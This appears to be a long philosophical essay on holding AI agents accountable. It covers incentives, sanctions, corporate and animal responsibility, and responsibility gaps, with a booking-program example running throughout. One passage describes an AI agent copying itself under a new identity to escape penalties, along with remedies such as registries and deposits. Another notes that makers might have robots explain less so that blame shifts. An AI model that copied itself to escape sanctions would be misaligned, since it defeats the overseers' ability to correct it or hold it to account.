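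The penalty in this model also punishes bad luck. Even a careful assistant buys a wrong ticket one time in ten, so a £25 penalty costs him £2.50 per ticket on average, which he will want his fee to cover. If the traveller could find out whether he had checked, she could penalise him only for carelessness. A penalty of £10 would then be enough, and a careful assistant would never pay it. An honest account of what he did is therefore useful to her even if she cares only about incentives.

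Penalties cannot deter an agent who has too little at stake. If the assistant has only £20 to lose, carelessness saves him £10 and adds at most £8 to his expected penalties. The traveller could instead offer him a bonus, which he would risk losing by being careless. A bonus of £25 for each correct ticket would make him check, but she would have to pay it nine times out of ten.

Penalties also fail if the agent cares too little about them. If losing a pound bothers him only half as much as doing a pound's worth of work, F must be £50, and if losing money doesn't bother him at all, no penalty is large enough.

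This model fits the firm that runs the booking program well, because the firm wants to avoid losing money and could take care by, for example, paying for a second check on every purchase. The program itself is a poor fit, since it has no money to lose and may not take penalties into account.

### Deterring, selecting and repairing

Deterrence is only one reason to act against an agent who has failed. James Fearon contrasted it with selection. Voters may remove a politician because they think her opponent is better suited to the job, rather than to deter future officeholders.

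Selection can work even when penalties do not. Suppose half of all assistants always check fares and half never do, whatever anyone threatens. If 100 assistants each buy one ticket, the 50 careless ones will make about 25 mistakes and the 50 careful ones about 5. So if the traveller's new assistant gets his first ticket wrong, the chance that he is careless rises from one half to five sixths. If she keeps him, the chance that his next ticket is wrong is about 43%, compared with 30% if she replaces him with someone chosen at random.

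But the replacement has to differ from the agent it replaces. A traveller who closes one conversation with a booking program and opens another with the same model has not selected a different agent. She might do better with a different firm's program.

A principal can also repair an agent without threatening it, by changing it so that it fails less often. A manager might teach her assistant what "flexible" means on a ticket, and an engineer might fix a program that loses track of a customer's price limit.

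One decision can serve several of these purposes. When the traveller dismisses her assistant, she can look for a better one, and the prospect of losing his wages may have made him more careful beforehand.

Fearon's definition of accountability requires a power to sanction or reward, so a principal who only selects agents is not holding them accountable. People also select objects, as when they choose a different umbrella after one breaks. Repair seems even further from accountability, since fixing a car's brakes does not hold the car to account. Deterrence comes closer because the agent has to connect the penalty with its own conduct, but a mugger can deter a victim from shouting without holding the victim to account.

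Dismissing or retraining an agent can be the last step in holding it accountable if the principal is entitled to an account, asks for one, and bases her decision on the answer. In Cranefield and Oren's hypothetical earthquake, the operator changes a rule after the robot explains how the rule delayed it. If he had changed the rule without asking the robot anything, he would have repaired it just as well, but he would not have held it accountable.

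### Whether retraining or deletion is a sanction

Suppose the booking firm retrains its program after a thousand complaints. Floridi would not call this punishment, even though the firm is responding to the program's bad purchases. A sanction usually makes the agent worse off, as a fine or a public reprimand does, and retraining may not do this to the program.

When the firm deletes a program because of its mistakes, the program loses something only if it has an interest in continuing to run. The firm certainly loses something, since it paid to develop the program. Deletion looks more like a penalty because we compare it with death, as Floridi does, but the firm would delete the program in the same way to replace it with a cheaper one, and nobody would call that a penalty.

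In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of research on the public's desire to punish AI, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) suggest that destroying a self-driving car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of software. They cite evidence that people do not regard being turned off as inherently harmful, so the public may not see deletion as much of a punishment.

Some researchers use "punishment" in a narrower sense, for a negative signal that trains a machine, such as minus points or a drain on its power. The arithmetic resembles the economists' model. If a developer takes off 25 points for a wrong ticket and 10 for the effort of checking, training will tend to favour checking in much the same cases where the assistant would choose to check. But the assistant checks because he foresees a penalty, whereas training can change a program that foresees nothing, so in practice taking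 off points works like a repair.

A program could in principle be deterred as well. Suppose a developer tells it that it will be deleted if it exceeds a customer's limit, and it then checks fares more carefully to avoid deletion. To show this, a researcher would need to rule out that the program was simply responding to a forceful instruction. She could compare the threat's effect with that of an equally emphatic request that mentioned no consequences.

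Tigard thinks people can hold machines responsible without making them suffer. As Vallor and Vierkant (2024) report in *Find the Gap*, he says that when we punish one another, we often want the future to be better than the past and don't necessarily think anyone deserves to suffer. We can likewise demand that an AI system do better.

This makes retraining a way of holding a program responsible, but it may also count actions that don't hold anyone responsible. A health officer who quarantines a sick passenger makes the future better, but she isn't holding him responsible for his infection. Tigard acknowledges a similar objection, that theories that justify punishment by its consequences may not properly distinguish wrongdoers from other people. He also expects sanctions to work less well on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. In one case he cites, a jury's 1983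 award of $10 million over a killing by a robot compensated the family but took nothing from the robot.

### Vulnerability to blame

Vallor and Vierkant point out that we hold people responsible even though they often don't know why they acted as they did, and hunger, tiredness and unconscious bias may affect their choices. They therefore think many philosophers misidentify the problem when they worry that nobody will be responsible for what an AI system does because nobody could foresee or control it.

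They defend this practice by its effects on people over time. Following Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they argue that blaming someone can make her more sensitive to other people's interests, even if she could not have prevented what she did this time. They say that being a responsible agent takes continual practice, like being a competent mountain biker and unlike being lactose intolerant, and that people need others' reactions to keep up the skill.

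Those reactions work partly because they hurt. Someone who has harmed a friend may feel ashamed, and may lose the friendship if she does nothing about it. An AI system can be told that it has harmed someone, but in Vallor and Vierkant's view it cannot feel the shame or fear the loss. They call this difference the vulnerability gap and think Tigard overlooks it when he proposes to make AI systems better at giving answers.

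Unlike the system, the people who build and run it can feel ashamed, but Vallor and Vierkant argue that large organisations often protect them from having to. In one of their examples, a clinician misses a diagnosis and her patient is permanently disabled. She may have no idea why she missed it, but she has to face him, and her confidence, reputation and career are at risk. In a second version, the patient uploads his test results to an automated system, which makes the same mistake. The only medical professional involved occasionally checks a sample of the system's diagnoses and has never met the patient, and nobody else has to face him as the clinician did.

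This kind of vulnerability is more than having something to lose. A man who felt no shame but hated parting with money would lack it, though a £25 penalty could still deter him. Vallor and Vierkant want blame to develop people's moral agency, and they don't think it is enough for a machine to behave well reliably. They think engineers can give an AI system better tendencies, but not a moral skill that depends on understanding why people object.

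This requirement is plausible for moral blame but too strong for many dealings between principals and agents. The traveller wants her assistant to buy the right ticket and tell her honestly if he didn't. She may not care whether he checks fares out of concern for her or to protect his pay. But she has a reason to prefer an assistant who is vulnerable in the fuller sense, because he will also take care when she cannot trace his mistakes.

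### The retribution gap

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we cannot hold an autonomous weapon responsible because we cannot punish it, as Danaher (2017) recalls in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. In an earlier article, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher asks what will happen if people want to punish someone anyway.

Danaher separates this from the problem of compensation. If a robot injures someone and no one was at fault, the law can still make its manufacturer pay, or a social insurance fund can. Retribution is harder to arrange, because it means punishing a wrongdoer who deserves it, and in proportion to what they did. Danaher's argument runs as follows:

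1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone to blame and punish, and many philosophers think that they are right to.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will look for someone to punish for what robots do.
4. Often neither the robot nor the people who made it will deserve punishment.
5. If people want to punish someone who deserves it and there is no such person, there is a retribution gap.
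6. So the spread of robots will produce retribution gaps.

To support the first step, Danaher cites evidence that people are quick to see an agent behind events and will punish someone who breaks a group's rules, even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. Experiments by Carlsmith and Darley also suggest that people match a punishment to how blameworthy the offender was, even when they say they favour deterrence.

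The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Danaher doubts that robots have the beliefs and intentions that culpability requires. Their makers may not have intended the harm or been reckless about it, and any blame they do bear may be divided among a large team, leaving each member with little. But a firm that ignores warnings about a program and releases it anyway may well deserve blame. Danaher accepts that it will sometimes be right to blame the makers, and claims only that this becomes harder as robots gain autonomy.

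A believer in retribution could also deny that there is any gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher grants this, but thinks the unsatisfied desire to punish will still have effects. People may find scapegoats, or lose respect for a legal system that seems to let the guilty go. Opponents of retribution may also see an opportunity to argue for a system that concentrates on reducing harm. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* adds that merely having retributive intuitions can't justify acting on them, though we still face the practical problem of what to do about them.

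Perhaps people will satisfy their desire for retribution by punishing the robots. Danaher recalls an episode of the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He thinks we would only be fooling ourselves if we did the same to robots, and that manufacturers might encourage us to do it so that they escape blame. In a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous, and less when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer who wanted customers to blame the robot would therefore have a reason to make it explain less.

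Others propose treating a company's senior managers like military commanders, who can be responsible for their soldiers' crimes. Danaher warns that this could be unjust. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, allegedly without his knowledge.

### Do people want to punish AI?

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 Americans and repeated the survey with a representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The agent was either supervised or fully autonomous, and participants rated it on four-point scales from 0 to 3.

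| | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible it was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much they wished to punish it | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People therefore wanted to punish machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, but they wanted to punish humans much more. Their answers about machines varied widely, so the average of 1.42 does not represent a shared attitude.

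Respondents doubted, on average, that punishment would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or serve as retribution (−0.89). They were more hopeful that the machine could learn from what it had done (0.55). But those who believed this most strongly were no keener on punishment than the others, whereas those who expected punishment to deter or to serve as retribution were somewhat keener. So the wish to punish a machine does not seem to be just a wish to see it repaired.

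In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested Danaher's idea more directly, using a scenario based on one of Sparrow's. They asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombs soldiers after they have surrendered. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an autonomous AI system for the others. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and of the general who had sent the aircraft.

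In all three countries, people held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one. But their average rating for the AI was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan, so they did not find it absurd to hold an AI responsible. They also held the general more responsible when he sent the AI. On average, the total responsibility given to the pilot and the general was about the same whether the pilot was human or AI, so people seem to have moved some of it from the pilot to the general rather than concluding that nobody was responsible.

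This supports Danaher's claim that people will look for someone to blame, though Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment. It also suggests that using a machine might protect the person in charge, because participants held the general who sent the AI system less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. Kneer and Christen note that *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) reports an experiment that did measure punishment, and that people in charge could avoid more of it by delegating a task to a machine than to another person.

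People's survey answers may differ from what they do when angry. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program offered participants an unfair share of some money. Some gave up part of their own reward so the computer would get less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

Punishing an AI system might therefore satisfy some victims even if the system loses nothing. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law punishes the developer when victims want the AI punished, or if it deletes the AI and victims feel that nothing has happened to it. They call for more research because there is so little evidence about which punishments people would accept. But even if deletion satisfied everyone, that would not show that it had deterred the program or held it to account.

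### Giving an AI agent something to lose

If an AI agent cannot be deterred because it owns nothing, the law could let it own assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers this as part of a broader proposal to treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up as they find useful. A society could then make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

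Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that have no owner to sue. Suppose someone builds a program that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. It keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then it harms someone. They compare such a program to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. Similarly, a court could seize the program's money or order it shut down.

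Where an AI agent has an owner, Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern form of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could grant to a slave to do business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. An AI agent could likewise need registered capital or insurance before it could trade, and could forfeit some of this money if it caused harm. They cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems with property can be deterred, as people and companies can, because they have something to lose.

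In the ticket example, an agent with £20 would need at least £5 more before a penalty could make it take care, and at least £30 more if only half of its failures were traced. The money also has to matter to the agent. A program that needs money for its servers, and plans its work to keep running, might give a penalty considerable weight. A booking program whose firm pays all its bills would have no such reason to care, and forfeiting the deposit would penalise the firm instead. The deposit could still compensate the traveller, but somebody else would have to bear any harm beyond that amount.

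The proposal might also be unpopular. Lima and colleagues found that participants wished to punish AI systems and robots but were mostly unwilling to let them hold assets that a court could take away. When asked whether machines should be allowed to hold assets, their average answer was −0.96 on the scale from −2 to 2.

### An agent that can copy itself

A person cannot easily escape a bad reputation, because faces, fingerprints and friends are hard to change. Leibo and colleagues point out that an AI agent might be able to copy itself, register the copy under a new name and abandon the old identity. Some company directors do something similar when they close a firm to avoid its debts and carry on the same business through a new one, known as a phoenix company.

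The price of a new identity limits how much a penalty can deter. Suppose an agent faces a £50 penalty but can obtain a new identity for £15. It will pay the £15 instead, so even if every failure is traced, the penalty adds only £6 to the expected cost of carelessness. Taking care costs £10, so the agent will be careless.

One remedy is to collect the money in advance. If every agent has to deposit £25 before it starts work, a copy cannot recover the original's deposit and has to pay another £25. This would be enough to make agents careful if every failure were traced, but it would also make starting more expensive for honest newcomers.

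Leibo and colleagues describe two broader ways to make identities harder to abandon. The first treats each agent as an individual. A registrar gives it a permanent identifier, links it to a human operator if there is one, and watches for banned agents that return in disguise. Language model providers could refuse to serve any agent whose registration has been revoked. Other agents might also refuse to deal with it because they could be sanctioned themselves, much as medieval courts could declare someone an outlaw and withdraw the law's protection.

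The second way depends on relationships. An agent may operate only if it belongs to an organisation and a supervisor, possibly another AI agent, has agreed to monitor it. If the agent causes harm, it faces the most severe penalty, but its supervisor may also lose some capacity, and the agents it works with may go on probation. A copy inherits the reputation of the agent that made it, so it may struggle to find anyone willing to take it on.

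This gives other agents a reason to notice bad conduct that a customer would miss. It can also be unfair, because an agent may be penalised for another agent's mistake that it could not have detected. It also runs into a difficulty that Ungless and colleagues raise about putting AI on trial, which is identifying "the accused" when a system is distributed or exists in several versions. If a thousand copies of the booking program share the same fault, taking one copy's deposit may compensate one traveller, but the other copies will keep losing track of their customers' limits until an engineer repairs the model.

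## Companies and animals as accountable agents

Courts already penalise companies, which have no body or feelings. A company can be fined or lose the licence it needs to trade, which is more than a typical booking program could lose. Lawyers find it convenient to treat companies as persons for these purposes. Philosophers disagree about whether a company itself can deserve the penalty, or whether "the company" is only shorthand for the people in it.

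In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost 200 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, but an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) takes the case from his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit and points out that nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm, partly because the law focused on individual guilt. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and thinks we could sometimes fill it by holding the company responsible too.

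As List admits, wanting to fill a gap doesn't mean that anything can fill it. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which no person is to blame, but we still can't blame the hurricane. He therefore has to show that a company is an agent with the right abilities.

### How a group can reach a verdict its members reject

Peter French, who wrote influential work on corporate responsibility in the 1980s, argued that a company is itself a moral agent because of what he called its internal decision structure. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, describes this structure as a chart of roles and responsibilities together with policies for making decisions.

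List and Pettit add an argument from voting. Suppose the booking firm has three directors, and its policy is to release a new program if and only if the program is both safe and lawful. They vote as follows:

| | Is it safe? | Is it lawful? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority answers contradict the policy. The firm could vote only on the last question and withhold the program, but it would struggle to justify this decision because most directors think the program is safe and most think it is lawful. It could instead vote on the first two questions and let the policy settle the third. The firm would then release the program for reasons it could state, although two of its three directors oppose the release.

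Priya agrees with the release. At least one director always will when a majority of the three accepts each of two premises, because any two majorities share a member. With three premises, it is possible that nobody accepts them all. In List's example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge answers "no" to a different question, so all three think he is not liable. But each question gets two "yes" votes, so a court that votes on the premises will find him liable.

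List concludes that we can't always divide a group's responsibility among the members who supported its decision, since there may be no such members. A democratic group that wants consistent judgements on connected questions can't always follow the majority on every question.

The judges may still be partly responsible, because they used a procedure that they knew could produce such a verdict. List accepts that people can be responsible for carrying out a group's decision, for authorising it, or for designing the procedure. He denies only that their shares must add up to the group's responsibility. The voting example shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members', which is an important step towards List's conclusion but doesn't establish it.

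### Pettit's conditions

Pettit thinks that a group, like a person, is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- **Value relevance:** it is an autonomous agent facing a choice between options that may do good or harm.
- **Value judgement:** it has the understanding and the evidence to judge those options.
- **Value sensitivity:** it has the control it needs to choose in line with its judgement.

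The ferry company seems to have met all three conditions. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had refused. The company therefore had a choice that affected its passengers' safety, had evidence about the danger, and could have bought the lights. An individualist would say the managers met the conditions too, and some of the blame surely belongs to them. But a company that keeps ignoring safety warnings as its managers come and go has a fault that replacing any one of them won't fix.

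Pettit writes in *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do* that when I criticise you, I assume you will understand that I am charging you with a failure. List thinks we can engage with well-organised companies in this way. Many have ethics committees and compliance departments, and we can challenge what they do and ask them to justify it. He contrasts them with animals, whose behaviour we can influence, but not by giving them moral reasons.

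### Speaking, deciding and suffering through people

A sceptic can reply that people do everything a company seems to do. List quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that saying a group believes something is an indirect way of saying its members believe it. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with research by the psychologist Michael Tomasello on how individuals coordinate their intentions.

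Quinton's view has difficulty with the court example, since no judge in it believes that the defendant is liable. List also argues that economists need to treat firms as agents with goals and beliefs to explain what firms do, and that this gives us a provisional reason to think firms are agents. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify as an agent, because attributing goals to the crowd itself explains nothing more. Critics of French object that companies often make decisions without following the official organization chart. That may make it harder to find out how a company decided, but informal procedures can still count as decision procedures.

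The voting example also helps answer whether a company has any reasons for a spokesman to report. If the booking firm released its program because it had voted that the program was safe and lawful, those were the firm's reasons. Tom could truthfully give them to a customer as the firm's reasons, even though he thinks the release was illegal. The firm still needs Tom or somebody like him to speak for it. List accepts that a company may respond to reasons only because its members do, but thinks it is enough that the company as a whole responds.

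Suffering is harder to attribute to a company. A fine reduces the company's assets, but the loss falls on shareholders who may have known nothing about the offence, or on staff who lose their jobs. The company feels neither the loss nor any shame. Christian List doubts that existing companies are conscious, because they lack the dense internal feedback found in the human cortex. Courtenage replies that we punish and boycott companies even though we know they feel nothing.

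A boycott doesn't prove that a company deserves blame, since it may be aimed at the directors. Fines can still deter a company if its directors take them into account. Companies can therefore be held accountable if accountability requires only a penalty that can affect conduct, but only their members can be if it requires an agent that can feel blame.

### From companies to machines

Since companies need no consciousness to be accountable on this view, List (2021) asks in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* whether machines could qualify in the same way. He suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronic circuits. He allows that either a company or a machine could be responsible for its actions if it met conditions much like Pettit's. He did not think the AI systems of 2021 met these conditions, but he saw no reason in principle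 why future ones couldn't.

List also denies that making a machine is enough to make someone responsible for everything it does. Parents greatly influence who their children become, but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI would be too onerous, because of the technical difficulties and because there are other ways to check a system's quality.

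Courtenage accepts that machines appear to meet the same conditions as companies, and rejects the objection that they can't be responsible because they aren't conscious. His own objection is that a machine's designers determine what it will want as well as what it can do. Suppose X wants Y to harm Z, and secretly limits Y's options to stealing Z's money or ruining Z's reputation. Y may still be responsible for choosing theft, if that is what Y wanted to do. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything except harming Z, then Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks that designing a machine is like altering Y's mind in this way.

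A company's founders also design it by writing down its purpose and rules, so this argument could also excuse companies. Courtenage thinks it does not, because companies consist of people whose wills the founders did not design. For example, directors who come to care about pollution can change the company's policies. A machine's users and developers also have free will, but they are not parts of the machine. Even a program that rewrites its own code does so by standards that come from its original design.

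List and Courtenage therefore disagree about one step in the following argument:

1. Some companies are fit to be held responsible.
2. They are fit because of how they are organised.
3. A machine could be organised in a way that did the same work.
4. So a machine could be fit to be held responsible.

Courtenage rejects the second step because he thinks a company also needs members who are free. List also observes that people make up a company but typically only cause a machine to exist. He concludes that a machine may be more independent of individual people than a company is, whereas Courtenage concludes from the same difference that a machine has no source of freedom.

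We can test their views by supposing the booking firm replaces its directors with programs, one at a time, while keeping its policy and voting rule. On List's view, the firm stays fit to be held responsible as long as the programs judge and respond to reasons as well as the directors did. On Courtenage's view, manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, so the firm would stop being responsible when the last human director left, even if it kept making the same decisions. It seems strange that the firm's responsibility should depend on one director. But if the two programs always outvoted her, it would be just as strange to say that her free will made the firm responsible. Philosophers are still debating such cases. The agenda for the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of humans and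 AI systems can be blameworthy.

Courtenage allows one possible exception. A robot told only to make people happy by being happy itself, and to work out how, might be designed loosely enough to have some freedom. He doesn't say how loose the design must be. This matters for language models, which developers train towards fairly general aims. Their design could count as loose because nobody chose most of what they learned from human writing, or as strict because developers can still change what they pursue.

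### Pigs in court

Courts in medieval and early modern Europe sometimes put animals on trial. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy sentenced a sow to death for killing a child. At Savigny in Burgundy in 1457, a court heard witnesses against a sow and her six piglets after the death of a five-year-old boy. It hanged the sow but spared the piglets. They had blood on them, but nobody could prove they had joined in. E. P. Evans collected many such cases in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906).

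Church courts dealt with pests, and might order weevils to leave a vineyard or be formally cursed. In the early sixteenth century, the French lawyer Bartholomew Chassenée reportedly defended some rats that had failed to answer a summons at Autun. He argued that they could not travel safely because of the local cats.

The court at Savigny exercised judgment in at least one respect, because it used evidence to distinguish the sow from her piglets. But the sow couldn't understand the charge or answer it. A lawyer couldn't pass on her reasons either, and Chassenée had to invent the rats' excuse himself. The thirteenth-century jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir objected to such trials, arguing that animals do not know good from evil.

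Prevention explains the killing better than it explains the trial, since the owner could have slaughtered a dangerous pig without one. A public hanging might have warned other owners to watch their animals, but then the court was deterring the owners. The ceremony may also have been meant to appease the child's family, or God, who commands in the Book of Exodus that an ox that gores someone to death must be stoned. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that the courts were trying to impose order on a world of accidents by treating inexplicable events as crimes. These explanations are compatible, and none requires the sow to have been accountable.

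### Dangerous dogs

In England and Wales, when a dog is dangerously out of control, prosecutors bring the case against its owner or whoever was in charge of it. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, a court can also order the dog's destruction. To decide whether the dog is a danger to the public, the court must consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether its owner is a fit and proper person to have it.

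The dog's record matters here as evidence of what it might do next. The Act also restricts certain types of dog, such as the pit bull terrier, and a court can order one destroyed even if it has never bitten anyone. This makes sense as prevention, although it would be an unjust way to judge a defendant. The owner is held accountable for the dog.

Dog owners sometimes feel that their pets are admitting guilt. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz had owners forbid their dogs to eat a treat and then leave the room. Some dogs ate the treat, and Horowitz sometimes misled owners about whether theirs had. The dogs' "guilty look" depended on whether their owners scolded them, not on whether the dogs had disobeyed. The look is therefore a poor account of what a dog has done, although a dog can learn to avoid whatever gets it scolded.

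*Probing Networked Agency* argues that dogs have a share of moral responsibility. The philosopher John Sullins thinks a guide dog deserves some praise along with its trainer, and that robots could share responsibility in a similar way. The essay argues that this holds for the dog but not for the robot, because breeders and trainers have to work with a nature the dog already has, whereas people design a robot's nature from the beginning.

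This resembles Courtenage's argument about design, but it can't show that dogs are responsible. Nobody designed a wasp's nature either, and a wasp isn't responsible for stinging. An undesigned nature might remove an excuse that robots have, but a dog would still need to be able to judge its own conduct to be responsible.

### Moral motives without accountability

Some philosophers, including Mark Rowlands in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), think that animals can act morally even though they are not accountable. Rowlands distinguishes moral agents, which are responsible for what they do, from moral subjects, which are at least sometimes moved to act by moral reasons. On his view, an animal that helps another because the other's suffering distresses it can be a moral subject, even if it doesn't think about whether its compassion is justified.

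In an experiment that Jules Masserman and colleagues published in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling chains, but one of the chains also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys came to avoid that chain, and one went without food for 12 days. They may have been concerned for the other monkey, or they may just have found its reaction unpleasant. Rowlands's theory applies to them only if their distress was about what was happening to the other monkey.

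Followers of Kant object that a motive isn't moral unless the agent can step back from it and ask whether to act on it, since otherwise the motive controls the agent. Rowlands replies that stepping back doesn't guarantee that the agent is in control, because its thoughts about its motives might control it in the same way. If he is right, critics need another reason to deny that animals have moral motives. His reply also makes it harder to explain why people are responsible and animals aren't by appealing only to people's ability to reflect.

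Floridi and Sanders count a rescue dog as accountable for saving someone, whatever its motive. Rowlands's position is nearly the opposite. He is interested in whether an animal cares about the one it helps, and he doesn't hold the animal responsible even if it does.

### Five agents compared

The table applies four tests to a typical adult, a seven-year-old, a dog, a well-organised company and an AI agent such as the booking program.

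| | Source of the act | Able to give an account | Open to sanction | Has intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | Yes | Yes, though she may misreport her reasons | Yes | Yes |
| **Child of seven** | Yes | Partly; she can cite a rule but may not be able to defend it | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| **Dog** | Yes | No | It can learn from a penalty but cannot understand it as a judgement | Simple ones, on most theories |
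| **Company** | Yes, through its members | Yes, through its members | Yes, though people bear the loss | Yes, if List and Pettit are right |
| **AI agent** | Yes, if it adapts and acts on its own | Partly; it can cite reasons, but they may be false | Doubtful, unless it has something to lose and acts to keep it | It depends on the theory of intention |

A dog is arguably more open to sanction than the AI agent, because it dislikes being scolded. The AI agent is much better at giving an account, because it can at least discuss what it did. So we can't rank the five agents by accountability until we decide which test matters most. The ability to give an account matters most to the traveller who wants to know why her ticket cost £140. Someone who wants to keep the next program from overspending may care most about openness to sanction, or may only need a good engineer to fix the problem.

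The company does well on every test, but only with the help of adults who could pass the tests themselves, and who explain its actions and worry about its fines. A booking program has no human members to do this, but the firm that runs it does, which is one reason to direct the traveller's complaint to the firm.

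## Who answers when software acts for someone

If the traveller complains about her £140 ticket, the booking firm may tell her that the computer made a mistake. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that as organisations handed more of their work to computers, fewer people would answer for the resulting harm. She described four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, with Nissenbaum as a co-author, find the same barriers in machine learning:

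- Many hands: so many people help to make a program that it is hard to tell whose mistake caused the harm.
- Bugs: developers treat errors as inevitable, so nobody regards a particular error as anyone's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as though it were a moral agent.
- Ownership without liability: a company claims to own its software but disclaims responsibility for it in terms of service that customers click through.

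The firm could use all four against the traveller. It could say that a supplier built the model, that all software has bugs, that the program chose the ticket, and that she accepted the terms.

### Answering without being to blame

Following Joel Feinberg, Nissenbaum thought in 1996 that people were to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty, and that they were accountable when they stepped forward to answer for it. On that view, a woman whose dog bites a postman answers for having left the gate open, but would have nothing to answer for if she had taken every reasonable precaution. This is stricter than Lechterman's reading of Nissenbaum, which is that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or an artefact did.

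The 2022 paper fits Lechterman's description better. Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's view with Bovens's idea of a forum. They think someone who is to blame is almost always accountable, but that people who did not directly cause the harm can be accountable too. An engineer may be accountable because she can explain the system, and a company officer because of his position.

Nissenbaum also distinguished accountability from liability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once a victim has found someone to pay for the damage, everyone else may escape responsibility. Accountability applies to everybody who contributed, and she wanted it to cover malfunctions that only waste people's time or inconvenience them. If the firm refunds the traveller without finding out what went wrong, its program will go on losing other customers' price limits.

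People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control, such as a pilot or a maintenance worker. The clerk who answers the booking firm's phone could easily end up in that position.

### Software in a broker's role

*Computers as Surrogate Agents* (Johnson and Powers, 2009) compares computers with people who act for clients, such as stockbrokers and lawyers. A stockbroker pursues his client's interests within the limits of his role, and his own interest is in doing the job. The booking program similarly pursues the traveller's aims within limits that other people set. But the stockbroker took on his role, and a program has no interest in doing its job unless its developers have somehow given it one.

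Deborah Johnson thinks a moral evaluation of the purchase should consider the designer, the program and the user together, because each contributed to it. She argues against Floridi and Sanders that treating the program as an independent moral agent separates it from the people who built it, installed it and gave it instructions. If a program does harm, somebody still has to repair it and make amends to the people it harmed.

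The comparison with a stockbroker supports her objection. A stockbroker's role includes a duty to tell clients what he did with their money. If a firm gives that role to a program that cannot owe anyone anything, clients still need to know what was done with their money, and the firm is the obvious party to tell them.

### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to find the person who should answer. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines there is no such person. He was thinking of machines that change their own rules while they operate, so that their designers gradually lose control of what they do. Sparrow's 2007 argument about autonomous weapons is similar. It can be set out like this:

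1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. Some machines cause harm that nobody could control or foresee.
3. So no person is responsible for that harm.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

This is a responsibility gap, the term List also uses for the ferry disaster. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) cites a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, which adds that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

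Most language models do not quite fit Matthias's description, because the numbers inside them stay the same while customers use them. But the second premise still holds. Nobody specified step by step how the booking program should choose a ticket, so it can do something nobody expected.

The scenario that Kneer and Christen borrowed from Sparrow is a problem for the fourth premise. In Sparrow's version, the aircraft bombs the soldiers deliberately, for its own reasons and knowing the likely consequences. Porter replies that such a machine would seem to be as responsible as a human in its place. The argument works best for machines that are too complex for their behaviour to seem to belong to the people who launched them, but that are not yet moral agents.

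### Control over the risk

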